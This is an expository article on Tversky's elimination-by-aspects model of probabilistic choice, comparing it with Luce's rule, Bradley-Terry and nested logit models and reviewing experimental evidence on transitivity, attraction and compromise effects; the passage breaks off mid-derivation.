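# Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model of choice and its use in inferring human preferences

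## What was wrong with the choice rule that Tversky set out to replace?

Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky published in *Psychological Review* in 1972, is a model of how people choose one option out of several. A person picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. They repeat this with other features until one option remains. Someone looking for a flat might first drop everything without a balcony, then everything above a certain rent. On another day the same person might start with the rent and choose a different flat. The model therefore gives each option a probability of being chosen instead of predicting a single choice.

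Tversky meant elimination by aspects to replace a simpler rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Economists still use Luce's rule, which they call the multinomial logit model, and machine learning researchers use it to infer people's preferences from their choices.

### Why choice needs probabilities

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, reviewed several decades of experiments on choice and found that people typically changed their choice in about a quarter of repeated pairs when the gambles were roughly equal in expected value but different in risk. In one large study, the economist John Hey had 53 people make the same hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions, and paid them according to what they picked. On average, they changed 11 percent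 of their choices between the first and second sessions, and 9 percent between the fourth and fifth. Only one of the 53 made identical choices in the last three sessions.

Some of this inconsistency may be indifference. Hey made people pick one gamble from each pair, so a person who liked both equally had to pick one anyway and could easily pick the other next time. But older evidence also counts against the idea that people have fixed preferences and just make occasional mistakes. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee asked people to accept or reject gambles with fixed odds and rising prizes. As the prize rose, people accepted more often, along a smooth S-shaped curve much like the one psychologists get when people judge which of two sounds is louder. A person with a sharp threshold would have switched from always refusing to always accepting at one particular prize.

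In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky thought that such inconsistency arose because the way a person weighs things up really does change from moment to moment. He concluded that "preference should be defined in a probabilistic fashion" (quoted by the psychologists Regenwetter and Dana).

The basic quantity is then the choice probability P(x; A), the chance that a person chooses option x when the set A is on offer. The probabilities of all the options in A add up to 1. Tversky's dispute with Luce was about the choice probabilities of individuals, which an experimenter can estimate by putting the same choice to the same person many times, with other questions in between. Economists often read P(x; A) instead as the share of a population that prefers x, as the economists He and Natenzon (2023) explain in *Moderate Utility*. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues show in *An Illustrated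 Guide to Context Effects* that a pattern can hold for every individual and fail for the population, or the other way round.

### Luce's rule and its other names

Luce's choice axiom is the assumption that each option x has one fixed positive strength, v(x), and that a person chooses in proportion to strength:

P(x; A) = v(x) / Σ v(y), where the sum runs over every option y in A.

An option's strength does not depend on which other options are available. Only the relative strengths matter, since doubling every v leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

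Now take two options x and y that both belong to A, and divide one probability by the other. The sum cancels:

P(x; A) / P(y; A) = v(x) / v(y).

The right-hand side does not depend on A, so if x is twice as likely to be chosen as y when they are the only two options, it must also be twice as likely in every larger set that contains both. This is the constant-ratio property, which economists usually call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

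The rule is attractive because it predicts many choices from few numbers. Ten options form 1,013 different sets of two or more, and nine numbers (ten strengths, less one because the scale is arbitrary) determine every choice probability in all of them. A researcher can estimate the strengths from choices between pairs and then calculate how likely the same person is to choose each option when offered all ten.

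The Boltzmann-rational model, common in machine learning, is the same rule in different notation. It assumes that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, r(x):

P(x; A) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(y)).

This is Luce's formula with v(x) = exp(β r(x)). Any set of Luce's strengths can be written this way, because every positive number is the exponential of some number. The positive constant β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is near zero, every option is about equally likely, and when β is very large, the person almost certainly picks the best one. The ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(β[r(x) − r(y)]), so it depends on their rewards only through the difference between them.

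With two options the formula shrinks to

P(x; {x, y}) = v(x) / [v(x) + v(y)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(x) − r(y)])).

That is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. AI developers use it to train reward models, networks that learn to score a language model's answers from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The multinomial logit model is the same formula; Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, treat the two names as equivalent.

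Luce's rule restricts choice probabilities even when only two options are offered at a time. A person who chooses between x and y, between y and z, and between z and x may choose in a circle, taking x over y, y over z and z over x. Under the rule, this circle must be exactly as likely as the opposite one, because both probabilities have v(x)v(y)v(z) as the numerator and the product of the same three sums as the denominator.

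### Ratio, order and scale

An argument against Luce's rule may count only against its exact formula, or it may also count against a much more general assumption that Luce shared with many other theorists. To tell which, we need to distinguish the constant ratio condition from two weaker conditions, order independence and simple scalability.

A person can break the constant ratio and still choose in an orderly way. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give the example of three airlines. Airline r flies to two destinations, s flies only to the first and t only to the second. The traveller is equally likely to want either destination and does not care about the airline. When the choice is between r and s, the traveller takes r with probability 3/4, because half the time only r flies to the wanted destination, and the other half both do and the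 traveller picks at random. When all three are available, r is chosen with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/4 each. The ratio of r to s drops from 3:1 to 2:1, whereas Luce's rule would keep it at 3:1 and give r a probability of 3/5.

Yet r is ahead of s in both sets. Order independence demands only this much: if x is at least as likely as y in one set that contains both, it is at least as likely as y in every such set. Tversky's formal version, which Davis-Stober and colleagues set out, brings in the rivals as well. Option x is at least as likely as y in a set if and only if, in any other set, putting x in the place of y never raises the chance of a third option z. (The definition makes an exception where the probabilities are 0 or 1.)

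Simple scalability holds if every option can be given a single fixed scale value, u, such that the probability of choosing an option rises with its own value and falls with the values of its rivals. For a pair, this means P(x; {x, y}) = F(u(x), u(y)) for some function F, and larger sets have their own functions. Luce's rule is one of many special cases, in which the probability is the option's share of the total scale value. Tversky proved in 1972 that simple scalability is equivalent to order independence, which can be tested by counting choices, without observing the scale values.

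A numerical example from Davis-Stober and colleagues shows how much stricter the constant ratio rule is than simple scalability. Suppose a person prefers x to z with probability 0.45, and y to z with probability 0.35. The constant ratio rule then requires the person to prefer x to y with probability 0.603 and, when all three options are available, to choose x with probability 0.347, y with probability 0.228 and z with probability 0.424 (to three decimal places). For the set of three, simple scalability requires only that z be more likely to be chosen than x, and x more likely than y.

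Psychologists have often used "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for the order condition, while economists use it for the ratio condition. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite a 1973 paper that found the term was already being used for three different conditions.

Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that, for choices between two options, order independence is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity, which is very easy to test. Strong stochastic transitivity means that if x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities. For example, if x beats y 60 percent of the time and y beats z 80 percent of the time, x must beat z at least 80 percent of the time.

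If fixed scale values exist, the two premises mean that u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z). Since z is no stronger than y, x is at least as likely to be chosen over z as over y. Since x is no weaker than y, x is also at least as likely as y to be chosen over z. To get from transitivity back to order, suppose x is chosen over y with probability at least 1/2, and let z be any third option.

- If y is at least even against z, strong stochastic transitivity itself implies that x does at least as well against z as y does.
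- If z is at least even against x, apply the condition to z, x and y in that order. Then z does at least as well against y as against x, so x still does no worse against z than y does.
- Otherwise x beats z more than half the time and y beats z less than half the time.

So x does at least as well against any z as y does. (Ties need a stricter wording of the condition, but the idea is the same.) A single trio of options that really violates strong stochastic transitivity therefore rules out every theory with fixed scale values, whatever its formula.

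### Debreu's recordings

The economist Gerard Debreu soon identified the problem, in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, as Rieskamp and colleagues retell it, a music lover is choosing between recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and the Debussy quartet, and is somewhat more likely to choose the Beethoven. A second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under a different conductor, is then added to the options.

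If the probabilities in the pair are 0.55 and 0.45, these numbers can serve as the strengths. If the listener likes the new recording exactly as well as the old one, its strength is also 0.55, and the three strengths add up to 1.55. Dividing each strength by this total gives Luce's prediction. The last column of the table gives the probabilities for a listener who chooses the music first and then, if the choice is Beethoven, tosses a coin between the conductors.

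| Recording | Pair | Three recordings, Luce's rule | Three recordings, music first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven, original recording | 0.55 | 0.355 | 0.275 |
| Beethoven, new recording | not on offer | 0.355 | 0.275 |
| Debussy | 0.45 | 0.290 | 0.450 |

Under Luce's rule, the Debussy loses more than a third of its share, and the chance that the listener chooses Beethoven rises from 0.55 to 0.71. This is hard to believe, because the listener likes Debussy as much as before and the new recording adds almost nothing to the options. It should take its share mainly from the recording it resembles. With ten equally good recordings of the Eighth, the Debussy's share falls below 8 percent, which is absurd. Transport economists know the example as the "red bus, blue bus" problem, in which the rule predicts that painting half the buses a different color would lead some people to switch from cars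 to buses.

Replacing the constant-ratio rule with a less restrictive formula would not be enough to fix the problem. Beethoven is ahead in the pair, so any theory with fixed scale values must give Beethoven the higher value. The original Beethoven recording must then stay ahead of the Debussy in the set of three, whatever the function F. But for the listener who decides on the music first, the order reverses, with probabilities of 0.275 for the original Beethoven recording and 0.45 for the Debussy. Debreu's example therefore violates order independence, whereas the airline example violated only the constant ratio. Simple scalability fails as a result, because it wrongly assumes that one number per option can represent everything about that option that affects the choice.

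The same mistake appears in choices between two options. He and Natenzon recount an example, credited in the literature to the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately chooses the better bicycle over the first one. Strong stochastic transitivity would then require the child to choose the better bicycle over the pony every time as well, but the child still hesitates because the bell barely affects that choice.

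One possible defence of Luce's rule, which works for exact duplicates, is to count the two Beethoven recordings as one option, apply the rule to the two pieces of music, and then split Beethoven's share between the recordings. But a listener who collects different conductors' versions would not regard the recordings as duplicates, and for that listener the rule's original prediction of 0.355 for each may be about right. Gul and colleagues argue that what counts as a duplicate depends on the person choosing, so it has to be inferred from that person's choices and not from the objects. Partial overlap is a bigger problem for this defence. Airline r shares one destination with s and another with t, while s and t share nothing, and no way of sorting the three into separate groups removes the overlap.

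Economists would trace the fault to an assumption about noise. Luce's rule also follows from a random utility model, in which a person always takes the option with the highest utility and the utilities vary randomly from one occasion to the next, provided that the random parts are independent and have a particular distribution. The independence assumption fails here because both recordings of the Eighth gain utility together on a day when the listener is in the mood for Beethoven.

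Debreu's and Savage's examples are thought experiments, so they persuade only people who agree about what the listener and the child would do. By 1972, though, Tversky could also cite several experiments against simple scalability. He responded by attaching the fixed strengths to the features that options share or lack, and making the choice between options depend on those features.

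## How does elimination by aspects work, and what follows from it?

Elimination by aspects assigns fixed strengths, or weights, to features, which Tversky called aspects. An aspect is anything that an option either has or lacks, such as "by Beethoven" or "has a balcony". The weights are positive and determine all the choice probabilities. Tversky published two papers on the model in 1972, *Elimination by aspects* in *Psychological Review* and *Choice by elimination* in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*. Later authors differ on which paper they label "1972a" and which "1972b", so only the titles identify them reliably.

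### The procedure

A person who faces a set of options goes through four steps:

1. Ignore every aspect that all the remaining options share, and every aspect that none of them has.
2. Pick one of the other aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Drop every option that lacks this aspect.
4. If more than one option is left, go back to step 1.

Each round removes at least one option and leaves at least one, so the procedure ends with a single option unless the remaining options have exactly the same aspects. In that case, Tomlinson and Benson's *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) gives each remaining option an equal probability of being chosen.

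The chance of choosing x is a sum over the aspects of x that the person might pick first:

P(x; A) = Σ w(a) P(x; A_a) / Σ w(b).

Here w(a) is the weight of aspect a, and A_a is the set of options in A that have it. The sum in the numerator runs over the aspects that x has and at least one other option lacks. The sum in the denominator runs over the aspects that some but not all of the options have. The formula is recursive, because P(x; A_a) comes from applying the same formula to a smaller set. The recursion ends when x is the only option left and its probability is 1.

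With two options, the first aspect settles the choice. Write w(x − y) for the total weight of the aspects that x has and y lacks. Then

P(x; {x, y}) = w(x − y) / [w(x − y) + w(y − x)].

Aspects that all the options share don't affect which one is chosen, however important they are. Someone may care more about safety than about anything else in a car, but if both cars are safe, the choice between them depends on other aspects.

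Aspects are all-or-nothing, so a quantity such as rent has to enter the model through thresholds. Suppose three flats cost 900, 1,100 and 1,400 a month, and only the two more expensive ones have a balcony. Let "under 1,000" have weight 2, "under 1,200" weight 3 and "balcony" weight 5. When the choice is between the two cheaper flats, "under 1,200" has no effect because both have it. The person therefore chooses the 900 flat with probability 2/7 and the 1,100 flat with probability 5/7.

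Adding the flat at 1,400 does not change these probabilities. The middle flat has everything that the 1,400 flat has and is also under 1,200, so no sequence of aspects can eliminate the middle flat and keep the 1,400 one. Luce's rule would give the 1,400 flat some probability of being chosen, because it assigns every option a positive strength.

### The three recordings

Debreu's example of the recordings illustrates how shared aspects affect choice. Suppose that "by Beethoven" has weight 50, "by Debussy" has weight 45, and each Beethoven recording also has an aspect of its own, such as its conductor, with weight 5.

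| Recording | Weights of its aspects | Pair | Three recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven, original recording | 50 + 5 | 55/100 = 0.550 | 30/105 = 0.286 |
| Beethoven, new recording | 50 + 5 | not on offer | 30/105 = 0.286 |
| Debussy | 45 | 45/100 = 0.450 | 45/105 = 0.429 |

When all three recordings are available, the weights add up to 105, because "by Beethoven" counts only once. The listener picks "by Debussy" first with probability 45/105, which leaves only the Debussy recording. With probability 50/105 the listener picks "by Beethoven" first, and the two conductors then have equal chances. With probability 5/105 the listener picks the original recording's conductor first. The probability of choosing the original recording is therefore 5/105 + (50/105 × 1/2) = 30/105.

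The original Beethoven recording is more likely to be chosen than the Debussy when only those two are offered, but less likely once the new recording is added, so order independence fails, as it should in this example. The new recording takes most of its share from the original Beethoven recording, which it resembles, and the Debussy's probability of being chosen falls by only about 0.02.

The drop in the Debussy's probability depends on how much of each Beethoven recording's total weight of 55 is shared with the other. If the shared weight is s, the Debussy's probability in the set of three is 45/(155 − s). As s approaches 55, this approaches 0.45, the figure for the listener who decides on the music first. If s is 0, it is 0.290, the same as under Luce's rule. For a collector of different conductors' versions, s would be close to 0.

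Luce's rule is the special case of elimination by aspects in which no two options share an aspect. The first aspect picked then leaves only one option, so the person chooses each option in proportion to the total weight of its aspects, and this total is Luce's strength. Tomlinson and Benson prove the same point in the notation of the logit model by giving each option one aspect of its own, with weight equal to the exponential of the option's utility. The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore elimination by aspects for options that share no relevant aspects.

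### Where the randomness comes from

Tversky thought of a sequence of aspects as a state of mind, and wrote that "the choice mechanism at any given moment in time is entirely deterministic" (quoted by the marketing researchers Kohli and Jedidi (2015) in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*). On this view, the model's probabilities arise only because a person is in different states of mind at different times.

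The formula describes a fresh random pick of an aspect at each step. The economist Daniel McFadden noted in 1981 that each pick has the form of Luce's rule, applied to aspects, so one could derive the model by giving the aspects random utilities and redrawing them at every step. But this derivation does not fit Tversky's description, because a low price could then be the least important aspect at one step and the most important at the next, within a single choice.

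Kohli and Jedidi proved that one draw per choice is enough. Each aspect's utility is the logarithm of its weight plus an independent random term from the extreme value distribution, which also produces Luce's rule when the random terms are added to the utilities of whole options. The person ranks the aspects by utility once and works down the list, skipping any aspect that does not separate the remaining options. The resulting choice probabilities are exactly those of elimination by aspects.

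The recordings have four aspects, which can be ordered in 24 ways. The Debussy wins in the six orders that begin with "by Debussy". Each Beethoven recording wins in nine orders, six that begin with its own conductor and three that begin with "by Beethoven" and put its conductor ahead of the other one. Weighting each order by its probability again gives 45/105 for the Debussy and 30/105 for each Beethoven. This works because Luce's rule holds for the aspects. When "by Beethoven" comes first, the odds between the two conductors are still 5 to 5, wherever "by Debussy" comes in the order. Kohli and Jedidi point out that independence at the level of aspects allows order independence to fail at the level of options.

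Popular accounts usually leave out the randomness. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, for example, describes a person looking for a home who decides which aspect is most important, sets a cutoff (a commute of no more than thirty minutes), removes every home that fails it, and moves on to the next attribute. This describes a single occasion reasonably well but misstates Tversky's model, in which the most important aspect is only the most likely to come first, and a quantity such as commuting time can have many thresholds, each with its own weight. A listener who always started with the heaviest aspect would start with "by Beethoven" and never choose the Debussy, but the model predicts that the Debussy gets 45 percent of the choices in the pair. A fixed checklist can also eliminate every home on the market, which cannot happen in the model because the person never picks an aspect that no remaining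 option has.

### What the model rules out

Elimination by aspects is more flexible than Luce's rule, but it still restricts choice probabilities. Tversky derived three conditions that a researcher can check by counting choices, without estimating weights. Batley and Daly (2006), in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models*, list them as regularity, the multiplicative inequality and moderate stochastic transitivity.

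Regularity means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. In the example, the new recording lowers the original's probability from 0.55 to 0.286 and the Debussy's from 0.45 to 0.429. Regularity always holds in this model because any fixed order of aspects ranks all the options, much as a dictionary ranks words. Of any two options, the higher is the one that has the first aspect on which they differ. The person chooses the highest-ranked option available. Adding an option either makes the new option the choice or leaves the choice unchanged, so it never leads the person to switch to another existing option. The model is therefore a random utility model, as Tversky showed by a ranking argument. It also cannot produce an attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option raises the share of the one it resembles.

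The multiplicative inequality sets a floor under an option's probability in a larger set:

P(x; {x, y, z}) ≥ P(x; {x, y}) × P(x; {x, z}).

For the original Beethoven recording, the left side of the inequality is 0.286 and the right side is 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. For the Debussy, they are 0.429 and 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The inequality means that beating one rival never makes an option less likely to beat the other.

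Sensible tastes can easily violate this inequality. A diner might want a very hot curry on half of all days and a very mild one on the other half. Offered medium and mild, the diner chooses medium on hot days. Offered medium and hot, the diner chooses medium on mild days. The diner therefore chooses medium half the time in each pair, so the inequality requires it to be chosen at least a quarter of the time when all three are on the menu. But the diner never chooses it then, because one of the others is always better. The diner satisfies regularity and maximizes utility every day, yet no set of aspects and weights can reproduce these choices. The model treats the importance of different aspects as independent, whereas this diner favours all the "hotter" thresholds together on some days and all the "milder" ones together on others. Kohli and Jedidi note that Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley proposed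 a more general model in 1974 that drops the inequality.

Moderate stochastic transitivity is a condition on choices between pairs, and it is weaker than the strong stochastic transitivity that simple scalability requires. If x is chosen over y and y over z, each at least half the time, then x must be chosen over z at least as often as the smaller of those two probabilities, whereas the strong condition requires at least the larger. The recordings example satisfies even the strong condition, so it is a weak test of the moderate one.

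Savage's example of a child choosing between a pony and a bicycle, with or without a bell, is a better one. Let "bicycle" and "pony" each have weight 50 and "bell" have weight 1. The child always chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, because the bell is the only difference between them. The child chooses the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, and the bicycle with the bell over the pony with probability 51/101, or 0.505. That breaks the strong condition but not the moderate one, which requires only 0.5. The weights therefore account for the child's hesitation, which no theory with fixed scale values could explain.

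He and Natenzon show why the moderate condition holds. Let u(x) be the total weight of x's aspects and let d(x, y) be the total weight of the aspects that only one of x and y has. The pair formula then becomes

P(x; {x, y}) = 1/2 + [u(x) − u(y)] / [2d(x, y)].

So the same advantage in total weight produces a weaker preference when the options differ in more ways. The quantity d behaves like a distance. Any aspect that separates x from z must also separate x from y or y from z, so d(x, z) is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z). Suppose that x's advantage over y and y's advantage over z are each at least m times the distance between the two options, where m is not negative. Adding these two inequalities gives x an advantage over z of at least m times d(x, y) + d(y, z), and so at least m times d(x, z). The preference for x over z is therefore at least as strong as the weaker of the other two preferences.

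Moderate transitivity rules out many patterns that weak transitivity allows. If x beats y 95 percent of the time and y beats z 95 percent of the time, weak transitivity would let x beat z only 51 percent of the time, while moderate transitivity requires at least 95. He and Natenzon also counted the possible orderings of the pair probabilities from highest to lowest. With three options, two thirds of the orderings that satisfy weak transitivity also satisfy moderate transitivity. With five options, fewer than one in seventeen do.

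Failing any of these three tests counts against elimination by aspects. But Batley and Daly point out that the nested logit model, a standard tool in economics, satisfies the same three conditions, so passing all three tests does not establish elimination by aspects.

### Preference trees and nested logit

A practical drawback of the full model is the number of weights. Even after aspects that belong to exactly the same options are merged, there is a possible aspect for every group of options except the empty group and the whole set. With n options, this makes 2ⁿ − 2 weights, or 1,022 for ten options. In *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (1986), the marketing scientist Hauser applied the formula to the 160 car brands then on sale and got a 49-digit number.

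In 1979 Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed a restricted version of the model that they called a preference tree. The groups of options that share aspects must form a hierarchy, so if two groups overlap, one contains the other. Hauser's example divides cars into Japanese and American, then into makes such as Honda and Toyota, and then into models. A tree needs at most 2n − 2 weights for n options, or 18 for ten options, but it cannot represent groups that only partly overlap. If buyers regarded Hondas built in the United States as American, for example, the Honda group would be split between the two main branches, which a tree does not allow.

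Tversky and Sattath proved that on a tree, elimination by aspects gives the same probabilities as a simpler procedure. The person starts at the top and chooses a branch with probability proportional to the total weight of everything on it, then does the same within that branch. For the recordings, the Beethoven branch weighs 50 + 5 + 5 = 60 and the Debussy branch weighs 45. The listener enters the Beethoven branch with probability 60/105 and then chooses between two equally weighted recordings, which gives 30/105 for each, as before. The two procedures still describe different thinking. In elimination by aspects the listener sometimes starts with a favourite conductor and never considers the composer, whereas in the simpler procedure the listener always chooses the composer first.

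The nested logit model also sorts options into groups, or nests, and allows the random parts of their utilities to be correlated within a nest. Tversky and Sattath thought it was similar but not identical to a preference tree. Batley and Daly disagreed, and proved that for three options, every preference tree has a nested logit model with the same choice probabilities, and vice versa. Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, gave formulas for converting one into the other in trees with any number of levels.

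These conversions match the probabilities for only one set of options. If the parameters must stay fixed when options are added or removed, the models can still differ slightly. Suppose the original Beethoven recording's own aspect has weight 10 instead of 5. A nested logit model that reproduces the choice probabilities for all three pairs then gives the Debussy a probability of 0.416 in the set of three, while elimination by aspects gives 45/110, or 0.409. McFadden made the same kind of comparison in 1981, working from pairs to sets of three, and called the models "for all practical purposes indistinguishable" in simple trees.

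Preference trees and nested logit models can differ more when utilities depend on measured quantities such as price. Kohli and Jedidi show that a simple preference tree then corresponds to a complicated nested logit model, in which even the correlations within nests depend on price, and a simple nested logit model corresponds to a complicated tree. A researcher can fit the simple version of each and see which predicts better. But where two models give the same probabilities, researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether people eliminate options or compare total utilities. Batley and Daly conclude that finding out would take experiments that measure something other than choices.

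## How well does it describe the choices people make?

Tversky's 1972 paper in *Psychological Review* included a first test of the model, with three tasks in which people compared dot patterns, gambles, and college applicants. Luce's rule predicts that the ratios from choices between pairs will stay the same when people choose from three options. If two of the three are alike, elimination by aspects predicts that the third will be chosen more often than those ratios imply, as the Debussy recording was. Exploring Economics' *the quirks of human decisions*, which retells the experiment, reports that elimination by aspects did better than Luce's rule on the gambles and the applicants but not on the dots.

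Luce's rule may be good enough for simple judgements. Rieskamp and colleagues think fixed strengths should suffice when the options are all equally similar or equally easy to tell apart, but they say most consumer choices don't meet either condition.

### Choices between two options

Much of the evidence against fixed strengths comes from violations of strong stochastic transitivity, a condition on pairs that every such theory implies. Rieskamp and colleagues collected the violation rates from three early experiments. Clyde Coombs and Dean Pruitt (1961) offered people gambles for money that differed in variance, and 25 percent of the triples violated the condition. Betty Griswold and Luce (1962) used gambles for cigarettes and found violations in 26 percent. David Rumelhart and James Greeno (1971) asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour and found violations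 in 46 percent.

These totals include both real violations and ones due to chance, because each choice probability is estimated from a limited number of choices. If people tossed a coin for every pair, about three quarters of the triples would fail. The pattern of the failures is better evidence than their number. Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini reanalysed several data sets in 1994 and found that people prefer one option over another more strongly when the two options are alike on some other attribute. Elimination by aspects implies much the same, because shared aspects drop out and a given advantage then counts for more.

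Jerome Busemeyer found this pattern in an experiment published in 1985. People chose between a sure amount and a gamble, which was either small or large, and he paid them according to the outcomes. Both gambles paid zero on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cents for the small one and 50 cents for the large one. People chose the small gamble more often than the large one when the alternative was a sure loss of 1 cent, but less often when it was a sure gain of 1 cent. No theory with fixed scale values allows this reversal.

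The model can reproduce these figures with five weighted aspects. All the options except the large gamble share the aspect "little at stake", with weight 21. The large gamble has "could win a lot" (28), the small gamble has "could win a little" (3), both sure amounts have "certain" (1), and the sure gain also has "guaranteed profit" (6).

| Choice | Observed probability | From the weights |
|---|---|---|
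| Small gamble over sure loss | 0.75 | 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 |
| Large gamble over sure loss | 0.56 | 28/(28 + 22) = 0.56 |
| Small gamble over sure gain | 0.30 | 3/(3 + 7) = 0.30 |
| Large gamble over sure gain | 0.50 | 28/(28 + 28) = 0.50 |

The match is exact only because the model has as many free weights as there are probabilities to fit, so the match doesn't test the model. But the same weights also predict that people would choose the large gamble over the small one with probability 28/52, or about 0.54, which an experimenter could check.

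Wickelmaier (2009), in *Multi-Attribute Probabilistic Choice Models*, fitted the model to larger sets of paired comparisons. In one survey, 192 people judged which of two drugs was more dangerous to their health, for all 15 pairs of alcohol, tobacco, cannabis, ecstasy, heroin and cocaine. Among the 48 men under 30, five of the 20 triples of drugs violated strong stochastic transitivity, which elimination by aspects does not require, and one violated moderate stochastic transitivity, which it does. In that triple, 35 men thought alcohol more dangerous than cannabis, 30 thought cannabis more dangerous than tobacco, and 28 thought alcohol more dangerous than tobacco. The moderate condition requires the last number to be at least 30, the smaller of the other two.

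Luce's rule fitted these judgements badly (p = 0.005). Wickelmaier got a good fit by adding two aspects, one shared by every drug except alcohol and the other shared by ecstasy, heroin and cocaine. The second has a weight of 0.140, ten times the weight of ecstasy's own aspect. It puts ecstasy far above tobacco, but it has no effect when people compare ecstasy with cocaine, because both drugs have it.

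The results for sound were similar. Thirty-nine listeners compared eight ways of reproducing music, from mono to five channels, and said which was more enveloping. Of the 56 triples, 23 violated the strong condition and two the moderate one. Adding a single aspect, shared by the formats with no distinct sound source behind the listener, improved the fit significantly. Listeners also favoured whichever sound came second. Neither Luce's rule nor elimination by aspects accounts for order, so Wickelmaier needed an extra parameter for this.

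Paired comparisons give decent support to only part of the model. They never test repeated elimination, because with two options the first aspect used eliminates one and leaves the other. Researchers also decide which aspects the options share, and adding a weight to the model cannot worsen its fit.

One published example appears to violate even the moderate condition. Mellers and colleagues (1992) used three gambles: A was a 29 percent chance of $3, B a 5 percent chance of $17.50 and C a 9 percent chance of $9.70. People preferred A to B with probability 0.59 and B to C with probability 0.72, but A to C with probability only 0.51. Rieskamp and colleagues use this example to illustrate a failure of strong transitivity, and they list elimination by aspects among the theories that can explain such failures. But the moderate condition requires the probability of preferring A to C to be at least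 0.59, so the model cannot produce these three probabilities. The shortfall of 0.08 might be sampling error, and Rieskamp and colleagues converted the probabilities from ratings of how strongly people preferred one gamble to the other rather than counting choices directly.

### Do people eliminate, or compare in pairs?

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, described elimination by aspects as a major new theory of choice. They also noted that most recent experiments had moved from counting choices to tracing how people make them, by asking people to think aloud or recording what they look at.

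Russo and Rosen (1975), in *An eye fixation analysis of multialternative choice*, recorded the eye movements of 12 students choosing between used cars. Each student saw 45 different sets of six cars and chose the best car in each set. The screen showed each car's make, year and mileage. When a student looked from one car to another and back, Russo and Rosen counted this as a comparison of the two. They checked this against two students' accounts, which confirmed 95 percent of the longer back-and-forth looks and 69 percent of the shortest ones.

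Across the three experiments, comparisons of this kind made up 73, 65 and 62 percent of the looks back at a car, against about 26 percent if the students had looked at random. Comparisons among three cars were very rare. A person who eliminates by aspects would check each car in turn against a feature such as low mileage. Russo and Rosen concluded that the behavior they saw "bears no resemblance" to this process.

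The experiment favoured pairwise comparison in some ways, though. The students had already rated all 240 possible cars, so they had an overall opinion of each one and less need to compare them feature by feature. The cars in each set were also evenly spaced in value, and none was better than another in every respect. The three words describing a car were so close together that the recordings could not show whether a student was comparing two cars as a whole or only their mileage. Russo and Rosen expected people to choose differently from a menu of 20 dishes, perhaps eliminating most by aspects and comparing the remaining few in pairs.

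This evidence counts against Tversky's description of the process more than against his probabilities, which a different process could also produce.

### The attraction effect

Some choices contradict the probabilities the model predicts. Suppose laptop A weighs 6 pounds and has a 15-inch display, while laptop B weighs 3 pounds and has a 13-inch display. A shop then adds laptop D, which has the same display as B but weighs 3.5 pounds. D is worse than B, but it is lighter than A. Adding D makes people more likely to choose B, which is known as the attraction effect.

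No set of weights lets elimination by aspects produce this shift towards B. D has no aspect that B lacks, so, like the most expensive of the three flats, it is never chosen and does not change the probabilities of A and B. If D had some small advantage, such as a 13.2-inch display, the model would give it a small probability and take most of that from B, which it resembles. In both cases, people choose B more often when D is added. No random utility model can produce this result, because all of them obey regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises another's probability.

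Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the attraction effect in 1982. Rieskamp and colleagues report that later researchers found it in choices among gambles, consumer products, job applicants and candidates in American elections, both when the same people chose repeatedly and when different groups saw different sets of options. The effect may be weaker than these reports suggest, because Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, found a smaller effect in choices between risky options than earlier work had indicated.

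Some experiments on the attraction effect do not test regularity directly. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013), which looked for the effect in perceptual judgements, compared choices from two sets. The first contained X, Y and an inferior version of X, and the second contained X, Y and an inferior version of Y. The paper defined the effect as a higher probability of choosing X from the first set than from the second, and the reverse for Y. A random utility model could allow this if the inferior version of Y sometimes took choices from X. Elimination by aspects could not, as long as the inferior versions have no aspects of their own, because X then has the same probability in both sets.

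A bad laptop can help a good one, and this may be because shoppers take the range on offer as information. If they see two laptops with 13-inch displays and one with a 15-inch display, they might infer that few people want the larger size. Castillo found that the effect also arises because people give an attribute more weight when an added option widens its range. Under both explanations, a feature's importance depends on what else is available, whereas Tversky's weights are fixed.

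### The compromise effect

In 1989 Itamar Simonson asked people to choose among cameras. One was expensive and high in quality, one was cheap and low in quality, and the third was in between. Given any two of the cameras, people were roughly indifferent between them, but given all three, they chose the middle one most often.

Rieskamp and colleagues proved that elimination by aspects cannot do this if the middle camera shares more with each extreme than the extremes share with each other. Call the extremes A and B and the middle camera C. Write a, b and c for the weights of their own aspects, and ab, ac and bc for the weights of aspects that two of them share. When C and A are equally likely to be chosen as a pair,

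c + bc = a + ab.

Since bc is larger than ab, c must be smaller than a. Now offer all three. Every pair is even, so each camera gets its own weight plus half of what it shares, and C beats A only if

c + (ac + bc)/2 > a + (ab + ac)/2.

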